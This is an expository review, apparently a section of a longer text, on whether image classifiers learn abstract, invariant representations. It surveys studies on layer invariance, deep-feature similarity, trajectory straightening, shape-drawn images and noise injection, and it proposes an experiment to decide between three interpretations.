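Accuracy, consistency and patterns of error all describe a network's output, but any abstraction has to happen in the layers before it. An abstract representation of otters would discard differences that don't matter to the class, such as the lighting, and keep those that do, such as the shape of the head, even for otters unlike any in the training data. It is easy to meet some of these requirements without meeting all of them. A layer that copies the pixels keeps every difference that matters, but it discards nothing. A layer that outputs the same numbers for every image discards the irrelevant differences along with the relevant ones. A list of all training pictures with their labels keeps and discards the right differences, but only for those pictures.

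### How far each layer moves

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, shifted, rescaled and rotated five photographs by increasing amounts. Their network had eight layers and closely resembled AlexNet. For each altered picture x′, they measured how far a layer's representation h had moved from that of the original:

distance = ‖ h(x′) − h(x) ‖

Small changes to an image greatly altered the first layer's response but had a weaker effect on the seventh layer, where the distance from the original image's response grew roughly in proportion to the shift or change of scale. The probability of the correct class was stable under shifts and changes of scale. Rotation usually lowered it, except for objects with rotational symmetry.

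*Discriminative Unsupervised Feature Learning with Exemplar Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2014 paper on learning features without labels, explains how to read such curves. If the curve rises steeply and then stays flat, even a slightly altered picture has a representation unrelated to the original's. A gradual rise means the representation changes slowly along with the picture. By this standard, the seventh layer's output still depended on the object's position in an orderly way, so the layer had not discarded that information.

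Azulay and Weiss later found that labels read out from deeper layers were less stable under one-pixel shifts. That finding and these curves can both be true, despite seeming to conflict, because a small change in a deep layer's response may be enough to cross a class boundary. A curve over a wide range of shifts also shows little of the small fluctuations from one pixel to the next, and five photographs are too few to establish a general rule.

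Zeiler and Fergus also tested whether a layer represents parts. They covered the same part of the face, such as the left eye, in five photographs of dogs, and checked whether the representation changed in the same direction each time. On their score, where lower means more consistent, the fifth layer scored 0.067 to 0.079 for eyes and noses and 0.107 for random parts of the picture. Covering an eye or nose therefore had a somewhat similar effect on the representations of different dogs. In the seventh layer, the scores for face parts and random parts were almost the same. They suggest that this may be because the upper layers distinguish between breeds.

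Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal showed that classes separate more clearly with depth, but the network starts discarding some differences between images long before the classes are clearly separated. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) found units in the early layers of VGG-19 that respond almost equally wherever the stripes of a pattern fall, and others whose responses change little under small local distortions.

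### Deep features as a measure of similarity

If a network discards the same differences as people, two pictures that look alike to people should have similar representations in the network. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 484,000 human judgements. In the main test, people saw a small patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. The distortions included blur, noise, compression, warping and errors made by image-processing networks.

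To compare two patches, Zhang and colleagues took the list of channel values at each position in several layers and scaled it to length 1. Calling the scaled list y, the distance is

d(x, x′) = Σ over layers of the average over positions of ‖ w ⊙ (y(x) − y(x′)) ‖²

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel, and w contains one weight per channel. With all weights set to 1, the method uses the network's features unchanged. The table shows how often each measure matched people's choices, averaged over six test sets.

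| Measure | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 63.2% |
| SSIM, an older similarity formula | 63.1% |
| VGG features | 67.0% |
| SqueezeNet features | 68.6% |
| AlexNet features | 68.9% |
| Another person | 73.9% |

Guessing would score 50%, and AlexNet's features close about half of the gap between pixel distance's score and people's. Networks trained without labels did about as well as those trained to classify, whereas networks with random weights were little better than the older formulas. Training therefore helps, even without class labels.

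Zhang and colleagues used patches of only 64 by 64 pixels, partly to keep the meaning of the picture from affecting the judgements. Their results show that deep features discard some of the same low-level differences that people do, such as slight warping, but not that the features keep the differences between an otter and a beaver.

Zhang and colleagues found that networks with better features for classification tended to agree more with people about how similar images are, with a correlation of 0.64. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later evidence that the correlation can be negative. It also questions whether a similarity measure needs deep features, and proposes one based on linear prediction. If such a simple method is enough to match people's judgements, agreement with people on small patches is weak evidence of abstraction.

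### Whether a film follows a straighter path

Distances show how far a representation moves but not in which direction. Each frame of a film is a point in the space of pixel values, and the film as a whole is a path through that space. The path's curvature at frame t is the angle between one step and the next:

vₜ = h(xₜ) − h(xₜ₋₁)

curvature = arccos( vₜ · vₜ₊₁ / (‖vₜ‖ × ‖vₜ₊₁‖) )

Suppose a bright dot moves steadily across a row of three pixels. The frames are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the steps between them are (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). The steps have a dot product of −1 and each has a length of √2, so the cosine of the angle between them is −1/2 and the path's curvature is 120°. A layer that recorded only the dot's position would output 1, 2 and 3, which is a straight path with a curvature of 0°.

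In 2019 Hénaff, Goris and Simoncelli reported that people represent natural films along straighter paths than the pixels follow. *Brain-like representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks* (Toosi and Issa, 2023) gives the difference in curvature as about 30° for people and about 10° for neurons in the primary visual cortex of macaques. If the first frame of a sequence simply fades into the last, the path is straight in pixels but usually more curved in perception, according to *Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories* (Hénaff, Bai and colleagues, 2021).

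Toosi and Issa ran 11 short films from the 2019 study through ResNet-50s trained on still photographs in different ways. The table shows each network's accuracy on ImageNet and the average change in curvature relative to the pixels. A negative value means a straighter path.

| Training | Accuracy | Change in curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.4% | +4° |
| Without labels | 70.2% | +7° |
| Adversarial | 58.5% | −16° |
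| With weak noise | 39.4% | −8° |
| With medium noise | 23.8% | −14° |
| With strong noise | 10.6% | −20° |

Networks trained on noisy or adversarially altered photographs straightened the films, although they had never trained on video. But the network with the straightest paths classified only about one photograph in ten correctly, so a straight path does not guarantee a useful representation. Straightening also depended more on the film than on the training. Toosi and Issa's standard ResNet-50 straightened 4 of the 11 films, one by 59°, and made another film 50° more curved, although they call straightening "completely absent" from standard networks.

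Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations*, also found that adversarial training straightens the paths that films trace in both convolutional and transformer classifiers. In standard vision transformers, these paths were more curved than in pixel space. Neither the anti-aliasing filters from Zhang's 2019 paper nor training for robustness to corrupted pictures straightened the paths as adversarial training did, so a network can be steadier under shifts or blur without making the paths straighter.

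On a separate set of videos, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 also gave the correct class a steadier probability over time than the standard one did. Harrington and colleagues conclude that curvature can be used as a substitute for measuring stability that takes little computation. However, adversarially trained networks are often less confident, which alone could make their probabilities vary less.

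Curvature is also hard to interpret as a measure of abstraction. A perfectly invariant layer would give the same numbers for all three frames, leaving no steps and no angle to measure. If only small, unrelated fluctuations remained, the angle would be about 120° in a representation with many dimensions, the same as for the dot in pixels. *Pixel-level Scene Understanding in One Token* (2026) reports an average of 103° for DINOv2 on natural videos, compared with 75° for its own model, which learns to record what is where in a scene. The higher figure could mean that DINOv2's representation makes large, erratic changes between frames, or that it hardly changes at all. Comparing the length of the steps with the distance between different objects would show which.

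### Pictures made of simple shapes

A drawing can leave out most of a photograph's detail and still show the same object. In *An Exploratory Study on Abstract Images and Visual Representations Learned from Them*, Li and Jiao (2025) redrew photographs with 10 to 1000 simple shapes, such as triangles. Their software adds one shape at a time, trying many variants and keeping the one that brings the drawing closest to the photograph in pixel values.

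Li and Jiao computed DINOv2 representations for 4000 photographs and versions of them redrawn with shapes, and plotted the representations on a two-dimensional map. Drawings with 10 or 30 shapes lay far from the photographs, while those with 500 or 1000 shapes overlapped considerably with them. Li and Jiao treat a drawing's distance from the photographs as a measure of how much meaning it retains.

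The map can't establish this, because reducing a representation to two dimensions distorts distances, and overlapping groups don't show that each drawing lies near its own original. More importantly, adding shapes also makes a drawing's pixels more similar to the photograph's, so DINOv2's representations could converge even if they reflected only colour and layout. A better test would compare drawings that people recognise with drawings they don't, at equal pixel error. Li and Jiao asked 12 people how confidently they recognised the objects, and confidence rose with the number of shapes, but almost any measure that depends on detail would also rise.

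Their classification results are easier to interpret. They trained and tested a ResNet-50 separately on each kind of picture, using 100 classes.

| Shapes per picture | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1000 | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29.4% | 43.8% | 50.4% | 57.1% | 65.6% | 68.6% | 72.1% |

A standard network can thus classify drawings without fine texture fairly well if it trains on them. This result doesn't show whether a network trained only on photographs could do the same, which matters more for abstraction.

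### Adding noise inside the network

A small change to an image moves the representation only in certain directions. Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, therefore left the image alone and added noise to the output of each layer:

new output = normal output + σ × random noise

Ren and colleagues ran each image through the network many times and recorded its "escape noise", the smallest noise level σ at which the network gave its original prediction in no more than half of the runs. Typical images withstood more noise than unusual ones. Escape noise was also low for images that a network tends to get right only if they were in its training data, a sign of memorisation. When the researchers gave some training images random labels, average escape noise fell as the share of random labels rose.

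In another experiment, the researchers removed all pictures of one class from CIFAR-10 and gave its label to half of the pictures of a second class, so that the two labels meant the same thing. As noise inside the network increased, predictions moved steadily from one label to the other. This did not happen when noise was added to the image or the weights. This suggests that the representation places equivalent classes close together.

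The evidence has limits. The two-label experiment is artificial, and adding noise to the image also shows that unusual pictures are less stable, so that finding doesn't depend on examining the inner layers. Noise added to the layers can create combinations of values that no image would produce. Ren and colleagues don't test whether escape noise predicts how a network responds to a shift or a new viewpoint. With very strong noise, the output no longer depends on the image. They use this to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that force a chosen label, but the signal was weaker in transformers.

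### Three readings

One interpretation of these results is that networks track surface statistics, such as textures and common backgrounds. The best evidence is that networks mostly go by texture when labelling pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, and that people often can't recognise metamers. Zeiler and Fergus also found a fifth-layer feature map that responded to the grass behind objects rather than to the objects.

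The strongest objection is that late layers contain orderly information about parts and shapes. In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) fitted a linear formula that converts a ResNet-50's last representation into the input of an image generator. Changing single numbers in the representation changed recognisable features, such as the size of a mushroom's cap or the length of a dog's ears. If the network ignored shape, a linear formula should not recover such features. But Wehrheim and colleagues used only generated pictures, and the generator may have supplied some of the detail. For example, a texture typical of one breed could lead the generator to draw that breed's ears.

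Another reading is that networks learn real invariances, but only for images similar to their training data. This fits well with the pattern in escape noise and with Azulay and Weiss's finding that labels are stable on typical pictures and unstable on unusual ones. Kauderer-Abrams (2018), in *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that augmenting the training data affected shift invariance more than the number of pooling layers or the filter size did.

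However, Madan and colleagues found errors throughout a range of viewpoints that the training data covered evenly, so familiarity doesn't guarantee stability. The best recent models also match people on distortions designed to be rare even on the web. Supporters of the local reading can reply that huge training sets have widened the region of familiar pictures. But unless they define that region before the test, they can use this reply to explain any success or failure.

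The most favourable interpretation is that networks have learned the categories but fail because of the input format or the test. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguished between what a system knows, its competence, and its performance under particular conditions. A person who fails to read small print may still know how to read. The best evidence for this interpretation comes from Shifman and Weiss, who made labels much more stable under one-pixel shifts by choosing the crop differently, without changing the network. Funke and colleagues' result also fits, since the apparent difference between people and models on minimal images disappeared under more equal conditions.

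This reading is hard to reconcile with excessive invariance. If a network gives the same logits to two completely different pictures, it has lost the distinction between them, and a fairer way of asking for a label can't restore it. The reading could also lead us to treat every failure as a matter of format, even though networks that learn to handle noise by training on noisy pictures may have gained a new ability.

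### A result that would tell them apart

An experiment could separate the three readings by training a network on rendered objects while withholding some viewpoints. Each object would then go through two gradual changes of equal pixel distance, one that alters only its surface material and one that turns its shape into that of another class. The useful measure is the ratio

R = movement of the representation when the shape changes / movement when the material changes

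| Reading | R at familiar viewpoints | R at withheld viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Surface statistics | Below 1 | Below 1 |
| Local invariances | Above 1 | Falls with distance from familiar viewpoints |
| Learned categories | Above 1 | Stays above 1 |

A high ratio alone would not prove that the network has learned the categories, since the representation could move a long way in the wrong direction. Objects at withheld viewpoints should also have representations closest to those of the same class at familiar viewpoints. If the network still mislabelled the objects, the experimenter could apply one fixed conversion to every picture, such as centring or resizing the object, without retraining the network. If this removed the errors, it would support the input-format explanation. If the errors disappeared only after training on the withheld viewpoints, that would support the explanation based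 on local invariances.

The experimenter has to know exactly what the training data contained, which rules out most models trained on pictures from the web.
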